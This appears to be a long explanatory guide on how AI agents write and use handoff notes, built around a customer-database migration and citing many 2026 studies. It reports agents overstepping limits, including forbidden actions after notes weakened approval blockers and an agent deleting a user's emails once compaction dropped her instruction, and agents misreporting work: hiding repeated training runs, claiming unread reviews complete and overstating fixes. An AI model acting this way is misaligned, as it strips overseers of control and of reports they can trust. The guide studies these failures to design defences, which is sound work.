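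| Work completed | 600,000 of 1,000,000 records confirmed in the new table at 14:18. One more batch sent at 14:21, result unknown. `count_copied.sql` gives the current figure. | Software for the count, agent for the rest |
| Failed attempts | Copying all the records at once, at 10:05, locked the old table and customers couldn't log in. The batches prevent this. | Agent |
| Uncertainty | A customer who edits an address during a batch may lose the edit. Not tested. Try it with a test customer. | Agent |
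| Rollback risk | Code from before 4f2a9c can't read the new table, so going back would hide any changes customers have made there. | Agent |
| Blocked | Deleting the old table needs permission from the head of data. Asked by email at 13:40 on 3 March, no reply by 14:21. | Agent |
| Next action | Check that no copying process is running, count the records, test the address question, then restart `copy_batches.py`, which skips customers already copied. | Agent |

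With this note, a successor can resume within a few steps. It won't repeat the large copy, because it knows what happened last time. It checks the 14:21 batch by counting instead of assuming the outcome. Before copying another 400,000 records, it tests the address problem, a step its predecessor might not have got round to. The "blocked" row is an addition to the study's fields. Like the action list in I-PASS, it names the person who has to decide.

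The note is also short, around 200 words. It leaves out the wording of the code, the dozens of successful batches and how the agent found the right file, because the successor can see these or doesn't need them. Chen and colleagues conclude that a coding note mainly needs to record earlier decisions, rejected alternatives and unresolved next steps. Web research needs longer notes because the findings may exist only in the conversation. In the same benchmark, the success rate on search tasks fell from 52.9 percent when the summary came early to 34.6 percent when it came late and had more findings to preserve.

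The harness should attach the last few steps of the log to the note, unedited. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how summaries change an agent's next action in a set of simulated apps. It measured how much the agent's choice differed from the one it made with the full history, with 0 meaning no difference. The difference was 0.149 when the recent steps were unedited, 0.233 when a summary replaced them, and 0.289 when they were missing. So the summary provided less than half the benefit of the unedited steps.

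*RECAP* keeps one step, the last action and its result, which may not be enough. In a further test by Min and colleagues, the agent kept one recent turn beside the summary, and its first action afterwards still failed about 11 more times per 100 attempts.

### When to write it

If the agent writes its note only at the end, a crash leaves no note. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, describes a harness, mini-swe-agent, that does not manage its context and crashes when the window overflows. Even a harness that asks for a summary when the window is nearly full may interrupt the agent halfway through an investigation, when it has evidence but no conclusion. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends summarising earlier, at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks.

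Writing notes continuously during the work protects against crashes. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires the agent to add a short entry to a file after each meaningful discovery, check, failure or design decision. The agent must mark outdated entries as superseded instead of silently overwriting them, and it may compress its context only after saving the current state to files. The drawback is that a successor has to piece the situation together from many small entries, some of which are outdated.

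Handoff notes are easier to read when the agent writes them at milestones, such as the end of a stage, because it has just reached a conclusion and can leave out the details that led to it. *AION* (2026), a harness for analysing data over time, requires a new snapshot after the workspace is set up, after a major change of plan, after parallel helpers report back, when a round of review begins and before the final review.

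Having the harness enforce such a schedule is safer than leaving the timing to the agent. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding model a command for summarising its work and rules for when to use it, but the model rarely used it before the window was full. Their results also mildly support choosing the moment by progress. The model solved 28.8 percent of tasks when the harness forced a summary at a fixed length, 30.4 percent with no summaries, and 31.7 percent when it followed a set of criteria for when to summarise. But the fixed-length runs also had a far smaller context, so the timing may not explain the difference.

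A note can even be written after the crash. In the handoff debt study, a model wrote the notes from the event log, so the predecessor didn't have to prepare anything before it stopped. A harness that keeps the log outside the agent's container can do the same and start the successor with a fresh note. But the log contains only what the agent did and wrote. If the agent chose small batches because of the lockout and never recorded the reason, a later reader would see an error followed by a new script and have to guess the connection.

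A combination of methods seems best for long tasks. The harness can automatically update the list of files and the last check, and require the agent to revise the other fields at each milestone. If the run crashes, a model can update the note from the log entries made since the last milestone.

The agent should record actions with outside effects as they happen, rather than waiting for a milestone. It should make one entry just before it sends a batch to the live server and another once it knows the result. If the second entry is missing, whoever resumes the work can tell that the batch's outcome is unknown.

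## Notes that lose restrictions or misstate progress

A handoff note can have an entry under every heading and still mislead whoever resumes the work. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send out a summary about a supplier before a deadline. The summary contains non-public security details, and the security team hasn't approved sharing it. A reviewer notices this, but the note for the next agent calls the approval a formality that can follow later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and tries to send the summary anyway.

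This note would pass a check for missing topics because it mentions the approval, but it no longer includes the rule that nobody may send the summary until the approval arrives. Sun and colleagues distinguish semantic availability, meaning the information is still in the note, from operational preservation, meaning it still limits what the next agent may do.

### Five ways to weaken a blocker

Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 three-stage episodes to measure how often blockers stop being treated as binding. A reviewer that can see the full record identifies the blocker, a generator writes the handoff note, and an executor, which sees the note but not the full policy, chooses from a fixed list of actions. The tasks include exporting customer data, sharing restricted documents and changing audit logs. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode and nobody granted permission later,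 so any forbidden action came from a failure after the review.

In some episodes the generator passed the blocker on in its original form. All of those notes kept the blocker in force, and no executor took a forbidden action. In most of the other episodes, the note was subject to one of five influences. The table illustrates each influence with a sentence that might appear in a note about the database migration. Where the researchers tried several versions of an influence, the figures are for the version that weakened the most notes.

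| Influence | What happens to the blocker | Possible result in the migration | Notes weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Repeated summaries drop its details | "Left to do: copying, old table (approval pending)" | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferral | The note leaves the approval to whoever comes next | "Whoever finishes the copying can confirm approval" | 76.7% | 60.8% |
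| Convergence | Repeated reassurance makes the objection look settled | "Everyone agrees that deleting the table is low risk" | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | It becomes a small change to an existing plan | "Delete the table on Friday as planned, and let the head of data know" | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | An earlier approval takes the place of the missing one | "The head of data approved deleting the test table last month" | 38.3% | 24.2% |

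A note counted as weakened if it turned the blocker into a caveat, postponed it, or left out something essential, such as what the executor could safely do instead. Some of these losses affect the executor's next step less than others, which is one reason the two measures rank the influences differently. Compression that preserved a fixed structure, for example, still weakened 27.8 percent of the notes, but nearly all of them kept the safe alternative and no executor took a forbidden action. Ownership deferral probably does more harm because it makes the approval the executor's own decision.

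The forbidden-action rates also depend heavily on the executor's instructions, which told it to treat the note as authoritative, stop for an explicit blocker, and proceed despite a caveat. An executor that followed them perfectly could still take the forbidden action if the note had reduced the blocker to a caveat. A successor that could read the policy or ask the security team might do better. The tasks were invented and the researchers applied the influences deliberately, so the figures don't show how often agents take forbidden actions for this reason in real work.

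Results also varied by model. Across all conditions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning on took a forbidden action in 58.3 percent of episodes, while GPT-5.4-mini never did. But GPT-5.4-mini's notes weakened the blocker in 22.7 percent of episodes, and another model might have acted on those notes.

### Repairing the note or checking permission

Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields. The stop status marks the action as forbidden for now, the prerequisite is the condition for lifting the ban, the responsible person is whoever can meet that condition, and the fallback is what the successor may do in the meantime. To find out which repairs work, the researchers gave each of 64 notes, nearly all of them defective, to two executors.

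| Change | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| Restore all except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Leave the note alone, but have the executor check for authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Leave the note alone, but strictly require authorisation | 85.9% | 0% |

In a related test with newly written notes, adding only the prerequisite did little to keep executors from taking the forbidden action. They took it in 81.2 percent of episodes with unrepaired notes, 73.4 percent when the notes added only the prerequisite, and none when the notes added only the stop status. In the migration, the prerequisite is roughly "approval from the head of data is outstanding", and the stop status is roughly "do not delete the old table".

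The authorisation check prevented nearly all the forbidden actions, but 95.3 percent of the notes remained defective. If an agent that receives a defective note also stops early and passes it on, the next agent gets the same defects and may not be told to check authorisation. It therefore makes sense to repair the note as well as require the check. The repair needs an undamaged copy of the blocker. The researchers had one because they wrote the tasks, but a real harness would have to save it when the agent first discovers the restriction.

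### Restrictions lost in ordinary summaries

Restrictions also disappear when nobody is applying pressure. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. She writes in a post quoted by Simon Willison that the agent "lost my original instruction" and went on deleting.

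*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the incident with an open model over 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session printed in the paper, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional email, so the agent may have been weighing the repeated instruction against a false account of its task.

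*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries lost about 36 percent of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, but only 6.2 percent of those about what to build. Losses build up because each summary draws on the previous one. In long runs with three rules against cheating, the first summary was missing about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the prompt asked for constraints.

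Shortening the history is dangerous when it removes restrictions. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never exceeded their authority when the summary kept the restrictions, but did so in 87 percent of runs when it left them out. Handing the work to a better model may not help much, because *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that violations depended on which model wrote the summary and hardly on which model acted on it.

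The most promising remedy is to copy restrictions forward word for word instead of summarizing them. In *Governance Decay*, this eliminated violations under every compaction method the researchers tried. Wang and colleagues have a small model read each user message and add any restriction to a separate list, which the harness attaches to the summary. The list kept over 90 percent of restrictions, compared with an average of 17 percent for summaries alone. But because it draws only on the user's messages, it would miss a restriction the agent discovers during the work. In the migration, the agent itself would have to add the need for permission.

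### Work reported as done

Agents also misreport their progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training language models. Both struggled and resorted to repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, though their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

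The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or relied on existing work. Owen and Bye note that the models hadn't written anything directly untrue. A successor could confirm that every sentence was true and still waste days developing a method whose apparent success was luck.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their context windows. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the planted faults, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file.

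These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem. They also tested dividing the work among helper agents. The helpers opened more of the files, but when a review was still incomplete, the final report hid the gap at least 83 percent of the time with every model tested. The main agent may have passed on its helpers' claims without checking them.

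*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports. Often the agent had done real work but overstated what it had achieved. One agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the program it connects to and reported that it should start normally, but it froze on the user's next attempt.

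A successor with limited time should probably start by testing the work that was reported as finished. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which had claimed completion. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, so the pattern is only suggestive.

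### Outdated facts and unmarked guesses

Some claims are true only of an earlier version of the work. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent uploaded a repair and reported that the live service was updated and healthy. The health check did run, but it tested the old version, and the new one hadn't started. Other claims become false after the agent writes them. Pandey points out that a summary from Tuesday looks the same on Friday, even if people have changed the code 40 times since.

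A successor that notices an outdated fact may still act on it. *STALE* (2026), which tested assistants' long-term memory in 400 scenarios, found that models could recognise a memory as outdated without applying the newer fact. They were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact. A "next action" such as "copy the remaining 400,000 records" can mislead a successor in the same way if the number is outdated, which is another reason to have the successor count the records first, as the earlier migration note does.

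Guesses cause trouble when a note presents them as findings. Yang and colleagues describe an agent investigating why a program played no sound. A helper suggested that one component might not be passing on the audio. The final report stated this as the cause, although no test had isolated that component. A successor relying on that report might replace a working component.

Mistakes like these can last through several handoffs. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents played in unfamiliar game worlds and left notes on the rules for the next player. When a note contained a wrong rule, the next note corrected it only 16 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the model, and repeated it 49 to 60 percent of the time. Wrong rules were rare, and missing rules were a bigger problem. The notes improved when the agent writing them could consult the full record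 of play, which is another reason to keep the log.

### Attaching evidence to claims

Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim of completion name the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the test, the record that supports it and what remains unchecked. For the migration, "login works" would become:

> At 14:20 on 3 March, at commit 4f2a9c, `test_login --both` passed for one test customer from each table. Password reset not tested.

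The earlier migration note already gave the command and the time. The commit identifies the version of the code that passed, and the last sentence keeps the successor from assuming that a successful login means the whole account system works.

An agent that chooses which part of an output to keep may choose the wrong part. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reduced the output of a code checker to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported that everything was clean. The line showed only that the checker had run, and a later run found an error. A long output can stay in a file if the note gives the file's location and includes the line that shows the result.

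Even the better migration note in the previous section may have presented an inference as a fact, when it stated that the single large copy had locked the old table. The agent may only have seen that customers couldn't log in while the copy was running. In that case, it should write:

> Logins failed from 10:05 until the copy stopped, which suggests that the copy had locked the table. Looking for a lock in the server's log would test this.

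Whatever the cause, the successor still knows to avoid another large copy.

A harness can check some of this before the successor starts. Pandey's program can run a separate command for each claim and list the ones that no longer hold. For claims without such a command, a model can compare the note with the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60 percent when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. Neither method can find information missing from the note, such as the repeated training runs that Sol left out.

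Evidence takes up space, so an agent should attach it mainly to claims that a successor will build on. If the agent wrongly reports that copying is complete, someone could delete the only copy of a customer's record, while a miscount of leftover files may do no harm. The agent also shouldn't mark everything as uncertain, because the successor would then have to repeat sound work. The case for attaching evidence is based on how reports have failed, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the evidence helps recipients make better decisions.

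### The pending approval

The earlier migration note gave the pending approval a "Blocked" label, a prerequisite and a responsible person, but no fallback. It also depended on that label for its force. A summary could easily reduce it to "permission requested", and a successor might conclude that the matter was in hand. A safer entry would be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stop status | DO NOT delete, empty or rename the old customer table. |
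| Prerequisite | Written permission to delete this table. Silence, a deadline or permission for another table doesn't count. |
| Responsible person | The head of data. No agent can give this permission. |
| Fallback | Finish the copying, keep both tables and ask again. If everything else is done, report the migration as waiting for permission. |
| Evidence | Request emailed at 13:40 on 3 March. No reply when last checked, at 14:21. |

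The entry begins with the forbidden action, so a successor that reads only the first line still knows what to avoid. The second line rules out plan assimilation and precedent substitution as excuses, and the third prevents ownership deferral. The fallback lets the successor make progress without deleting anything. Without it, a successor told to complete the migration would have to either disobey the entry or do nothing.

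The harness should copy this entry unchanged into every later note and summary. A successor may lift the block only by adding the head of data's reply and its date, and should leave the original entry visible. Until that reply arrives, the operator can also remove the agent's permission to delete database tables, which would protect the customer records even if a successor never read the note.

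## Taking over from another agent

A successor starts with a request, a handoff note and a set of files, and these may conflict. The successor has to work out which to trust, and then whether the earlier work is worth continuing.

### What to check before changing anything

KC and Budathoki gave every successor in their experiments the same rules. The original request is the authority on what the task requires, the predecessor's notes are history to verify, and the successor should start from scratch only if the existing changes are clearly wrong. With some additions for work that reaches beyond the files, those rules become a routine:

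1. Read the original request in its original wording, along with anything the user changed later. A note describes the task as the predecessor understood it, and that understanding may be what went wrong.
2. Read the note as evidence, and separate what the predecessor observed from what it inferred. Restrictions are the exception: obey them until someone with the authority lifts them. Obeying an outdated restriction usually costs a delay, while ignoring a valid one could cost a customer database.
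3. Compare the note with the files and the outside systems, without changing either. In the database migration, this includes counting the copied records.
4. Rerun the last check before editing. If a login test that passed for the predecessor now fails, something has changed since, or the note was wrong. A successor that edits first can't tell whether its own edit caused the failure.
5. Write down what remains, working from the request and not from the note's "next action". The list should include blocked actions and who can unblock them.
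6. Decide whether to continue with the full record, continue with less of it, or restart.

There is little direct evidence for the routine as a whole. KC and Budathoki gave their rules to all the successors, so we can't tell from their results how much the rules helped. But the fifth step addresses a measured weakness. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 739 invented tasks in which, for example, the user had already chosen a plan or an address change had already gone through. Given the complete history, GPT-5.4 met 94.5 percent of the requirements in an average task, the best result of the six, but it met every requirement in only 57.9 percent of tasks. A successor can have all the information and still overlook one item, and a written list gives it something to check its plan against.

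The sixth step is the hardest, because the predecessor's record can be a help or a burden.

### The handoff tax study

Ganz and colleagues measured what happens when a coding agent changes models partway through a task. They used a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one from each of two families: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The tasks were the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. They tested handoffs from the weaker model to the stronger one and the reverse.

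They chose seven switch points for each direction, based on how long the starting model usually works on repairs of similar difficulty. The earliest was the step by which 5 percent of the starting model's solo runs had ended, and the latest the step by which half had. On a repair of medium difficulty, Haiku handed over after 35 to 66 steps, and Opus, which needs fewer steps, after 8 to 23.

The edited files always stayed in place. What varied was the record of the earlier work, which the successor received in one of four forms:

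- the full record, with no sign that the model had changed
- a summary written by the outgoing model
- a summary that the incoming model wrote after reading the full record
- no record, only a message that a previous agent had worked on the task and its file changes were still there

The experiment tested 56 combinations of seven switch points, four forms and two directions, plus each of the two models working alone. Running all 58 setups on 500 tasks in each of two families took 58,000 runs. Some runs finished before the switch point, so the comparison covers only tasks that reached the switch under all four forms. These tasks differ between the two directions, so a model's solo score does too.

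The main measure is quality recovery, the share of the strong model's advantage that a pair of models regains:

quality recovery = (pair − weak alone) / (strong alone − weak alone)

A pair that does no better than the weak model scores 0 percent, and a pair that matches the strong model scores 100. When Sol took over from Luna with the files but no record, the pair solved 79.7 percent of tasks. Luna alone solved 58.7 percent and Sol alone 83.7 percent, so quality recovery was

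(79.7 − 58.7) / (83.7 − 58.7) = 21 / 25 = 84 percent.

The published figures are averages of this calculation over the seven switch points, so some differ by a point or two from what you would get by calculating from the average scores.

| What the successor received | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and full record | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
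| Files and predecessor's summary | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Files and successor's own summary | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Files only | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

Working without a record gave the best results when a strong model took over from a weak one, and the worst when a weak model took over from a strong one.

Dropping the record let Sol solve 12.2 more tasks per hundred, but Opus only 3.1 more. In the other direction, Haiku solved 4.7 fewer and Luna 5.6 fewer without it. These four differences are all unlikely to come from which tasks happened to be in the sample. However, each combination ran only once per task, so the study didn't measure how much results vary between attempts by the same models. The case for dropping the record rather than summarising it is also weaker for Claude, because Opus did about as well with Haiku's summary as with the files alone.

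Late rescues were less successful. With the full record, Opus regained 57 percent of its advantage at the three earliest switch points and 39 percent at the four latest. Sol regained 44 and 30 percent.

A similar reversal appears outside coding. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models between linked tasks in online shopping, travel planning and web search. When Qwen3.5-27B took over from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it completed 29.9 percent of the remaining tasks with summaries of the earlier work and 23.7 percent with the full history. When the small model took over from the large one, it completed 14.7 percent with summaries and 28.6 percent with the full history.

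A weak model's record doesn't always hold back the model that takes over. Ganz and colleagues also passed on the full record in two other kinds of work. In conversations where the user revealed the requirements gradually, Opus regained 86 percent of its advantage, probably because the model that finishes is the first to see the whole request. In difficult web searches, Sol regained 96 percent. They didn't test other forms of record in these two kinds of work, so the advice to drop the full record is based mainly on software repairs.

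### What continuing costs

A user who switches from Haiku to Opus because Haiku is struggling probably expects to save something by keeping the work done so far. On average, the full record made continuing the most expensive option:

| Option | Total cost per task | Spent after the switch | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus continues with the full record | $1.61 | $1.43 | 69.2% |
| Opus continues with Haiku's summary | $0.75 | $0.57 | 71.8% |
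| Opus continues with the files only | $0.81 | $0.63 | 72.4% |
| Abandon the work and restart with Opus | $0.90 | $0.72 | 79.2% |
| Use Opus from the start | $0.72 | – | 79.2% |

Haiku's unfinished run cost about $0.18, which the user can't recover by the time of the switch. Having Opus continue that run costs another $1.43, while restarting with Opus costs another $0.72 and solves ten more tasks per hundred. Even letting Haiku finish and then running Opus from scratch would cost only $1.12 in total.

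Continuing from Haiku's full record is expensive because Opus has to process it again at every step, at Opus's prices. Each step after the switch cost 2.2 times as much as with Haiku's summary. Opus took about as many steps with the full record as with the summary, so it didn't get the saving that made long logs worthwhile in KC and Budathoki's experiments.

Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures by adding the cost of Haiku's partial run to the results of Opus's ordinary solo runs, which is fair if the harness can return the workspace exactly to its original state. The cost of continuing with only the files is also uncertain. A second comparison in the paper, on nearly the same tasks, puts it at $0.94, which would make restarting cheaper as well as more successful.

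Prices affect the comparison for the GPT pair, because Sol costs about eight times as much per task as Luna. Continuing with the full record cost $0.36 per task, less than the $0.47 for using Sol from the start, but solved only 67.5 percent of tasks. Continuing with just the files cost $0.50 and solved 79.7 percent. Restarting would cost one cent more and solve 83.7 percent.

Switching down to a cheaper model is a more reasonable trade-off. When Haiku took over from Opus with the full record, the pair solved 65.6 percent of tasks for $0.51 each. On the same tasks, Haiku alone solved 54.6 percent for $0.41 and Opus alone solved 75.8 percent for $0.85. Dropping the record here raised the cost to $0.59 because Haiku needed more steps, presumably to repeat what Opus had already worked out.

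### Why a weak model's record can hurt

The length of the record explains much of the cost but little of the lost quality. Luna's summaries were much shorter than its full record, yet Sol regained 40 percent of its advantage with the summary and 36 percent with the record, compared with 84 percent with neither. Length also can't explain why weak models do better with a strong model's long record. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that the value of another model's partial reasoning depended on the task and the receiving model's competence, not just on the reasoning's length.

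Another possible explanation is that models have trouble continuing from text in an unfamiliar style. If so, a summary in the successor's own words should help. But Sol did no better with its own summary than with Luna's, and Opus did worse with its own than with Haiku's. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its success rate only from 69.3 to 70.5 percent.

Models can also be misled by text in their own style. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) took maths problems that 15 open models could reliably solve and inserted part of each model's own reasoning about a different problem. The models reached the right answer 75 percent of the time on average. The model with the best maths scores recovered in only 33 percent of cases, while one of the smallest recovered in 98 percent, so general ability doesn't guarantee that a successor will notice when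 the reasoning it inherits has gone wrong.

The quality results fit anchoring best, meaning that the successor builds on its predecessor's mistake instead of looking at the problem afresh. A summary that repeats a mistaken diagnosis would then do almost as much harm as the full record, and with Sol it did. Sol's step counts also fit anchoring. After taking over, it worked for about 7 steps with the full record, 8 with Luna's summary and 15 with only the files, compared with 17 when it did the whole task alone. It seems to have accepted Luna's account and finished early. Opus showed no such difference in steps, and it also gained less when the record was removed. Anchoring is still an inference, because Ganz and colleagues didn't vary whether the predecessor's diagnosis was right.

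Successors may also copy their predecessors' working habits. In one of Choi and colleagues' shopping tasks, the small model searched with short phrases and bought the wrong item. Given the larger model's history, it wrote more detailed searches and bought the right one. The larger model, given the small one's history, mentioned budgets and verification almost as rarely as the small one did. Copying would explain both the small model's gains and the larger model's losses. Inherited mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because the gains and losses shrank but persisted when the researchers compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures.

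It also helps explain why full logs were useful between the similar-sized models in KC and Budathoki's study. The diagnoses and habits of a model about as capable as the successor do less harm, and the successor still avoids having to rediscover what that model found. Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks from the files alone, gained the most from Qwen's log, but with three successors this is only suggestive. The instruction to treat the log as history may also have helped, since Opus and Sol received the full record without it.

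After several switches, one record can contain the work of both strong and weak models. Choi and colleagues suggest that when a strong model takes over, only the weak model's parts should be summarised and the strong model's parts kept word for word. In tests with four pairs of models, this did better than passing on the full record in all 16 comparisons, and better than summarising the whole record in 11.

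### When to restart

A successor should ignore what the earlier work cost and compare the options by their remaining cost and chance of success. When a strong model takes over a software repair from a much weaker one, restarting is usually the better choice, provided that nothing outside the workspace has changed and the budget covers a full run. If money is short, the next best choice is to keep the edits and either drop the record or reduce it to a summary. Very hard repairs may be an exception. On those, Opus cost less when given a summary or the files alone than when it worked from the start, and it regained 65 to 74 percent of its advantage, but there were only about 24 such tasks at each switch point.

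A weak model taking over from a strong one should normally continue, with the full record if it fits. Between similar models, continuing is a sensible default unless the attempt shows signs of failing. Restarting without such signs throws away good work. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that always restarting at the tenth step lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points. When the researchers restarted 30 failed runs at points where they estimated that restarting would do better, 39 percent of the fresh attempts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26 percent for continuing. However, they already knew that those runs had failed, an advantage a successor doesn't have.

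An agent that can't tell whether its predecessor's edits are any good can start over and keep those edits available. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to watch a coding agent and stop runs that looked likely to fail. The same agent then started over with an empty context. It could inspect, apply or discard the old edits, which were saved as a patch that was labelled unverified and not applied at first.

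Wang and colleagues set the monitor to catch many failures, so it also stopped about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. With Qwen3.6-27B, restarting from nothing raised the success rate only from 66.6 to 66.8 percent, while restarting with the optional patch raised it to 71.8 percent. Of the runs the monitor had stopped by mistake, 27.5 percent failed after a restart from nothing, compared with 8.8 percent after a restart with the patch. Restarting with the patch used 44 percent more tokens than letting each run finish, and restarting from nothing used 18 percent more. Wang and colleagues tested the method only with the same model before and after the restart, but it seems well suited to a stronger successor, which could use the weaker model's edits without reading the reasoning behind them.

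A successor can also return to an intermediate point in the earlier run. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes an agent that can return to an earlier checkpoint of its choice after a reviewer rejects its work. This suits a run that began well and then went wrong at an identifiable point.

All this evidence in favour of restarting comes from software tasks in workspaces that a harness can reset. If the predecessor has made payments, sent messages or changed a live database, a restart may repeat those actions. The successor can still rethink the approach from the beginning and discard the predecessor's reasoning and code, but it has to keep the list of actions already taken outside the workspace, the choices the user has confirmed and any restrictions in force.

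Li and colleagues' results show the value of keeping those facts. In their tasks, earlier choices and completed operations limited what the successor should do next. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 44.7 percent of tasks when it had only the most recent part of the history. With an organised record of the same length, covering facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work, it did so in 52.1 percent, and with the full history in 57.9 percent. All six models had higher average scores with the full history than with either short version. A shorter record can be better if it omits a doubtful diagnosis, but not if it omits a decision the successor must respect.

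Suppose a stronger model takes over the customer migration with 600,000 records already copied. It may well write a better copying script, but it shouldn't empty the new table and start again, because that would erase any changes customers have made there. It needs the entry that forbids deleting the old table and the record of the login failures during the single large copy, but it can set aside its predecessor's theory of what caused them. A weaker model should receive all of this and the full log, so that it can test each batch as its predecessor did.

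## Handing the work to a person

A weaker model can benefit from its predecessor's full log, but a person rarely has time to read it. At 240 words a minute, a person would need nearly an hour to read a typical log from KC and Budathoki's main experiment, but only about two minutes to read the structured note.

Logs are also hard for people to follow. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers who regularly use agents. Ten of them often watched the agent for mistakes, and one stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the record of the agent's steps illegible. One person who said "I basically trust it" couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing at all.

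An engineer who takes over a database migration may know things the agent didn't, for example that a product launch on Friday makes it a bad day to risk locking customers out. The agent can't put such facts in its note, but it can give the reason for each decision so that the engineer can spot a reason that doesn't hold.

The person is also responsible for the result. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites one study which found that coding agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the code, and another which found that developers felt less ownership of code as the agent became more autonomous. Someone who takes over from an agent can therefore be responsible for work they haven't read and don't think of as theirs.

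### Taking over after only watching

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of factories and cockpits automate whatever they can and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Operators lose their skills from lack of practice, yet they usually have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. Even motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

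Understanding also takes time to build. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has only minimal information to act on. A user who gets an agent's alert during a meeting is in much the same position.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, which then failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was going on. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from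 active to passive processing, in which people follow a decision instead of working it out themselves and so understand it less well.

Good results can hide a user's loss of situation awareness. The review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment in which people either planned a route for an agent or had the computer propose one. They did better on the task with the computer's route, but their situation awareness was significantly worse. Similarly, a user whose agent has been working well may be badly prepared to take over.

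One remedy is to leave people some of the decisions. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) had 30 students eliminate moving boxes on a screen with ten different levels of computer help. The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out, and with fewer when the computer also suggested strategies. But this game is much simpler than supervising a migration, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the results of the few systematic studies of levels of automation as "somewhat mixed".

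Automation can also conceal a fault until it is serious. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot didn't notice the problem until the autopilot failed. The jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge advises that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An agent's copying script that silently retries failed batches could similarly mislead people, because progress looks normal until the retries stop working. The script should report the number of retries along with the number of records.

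### Studies of people and agents' unfinished work

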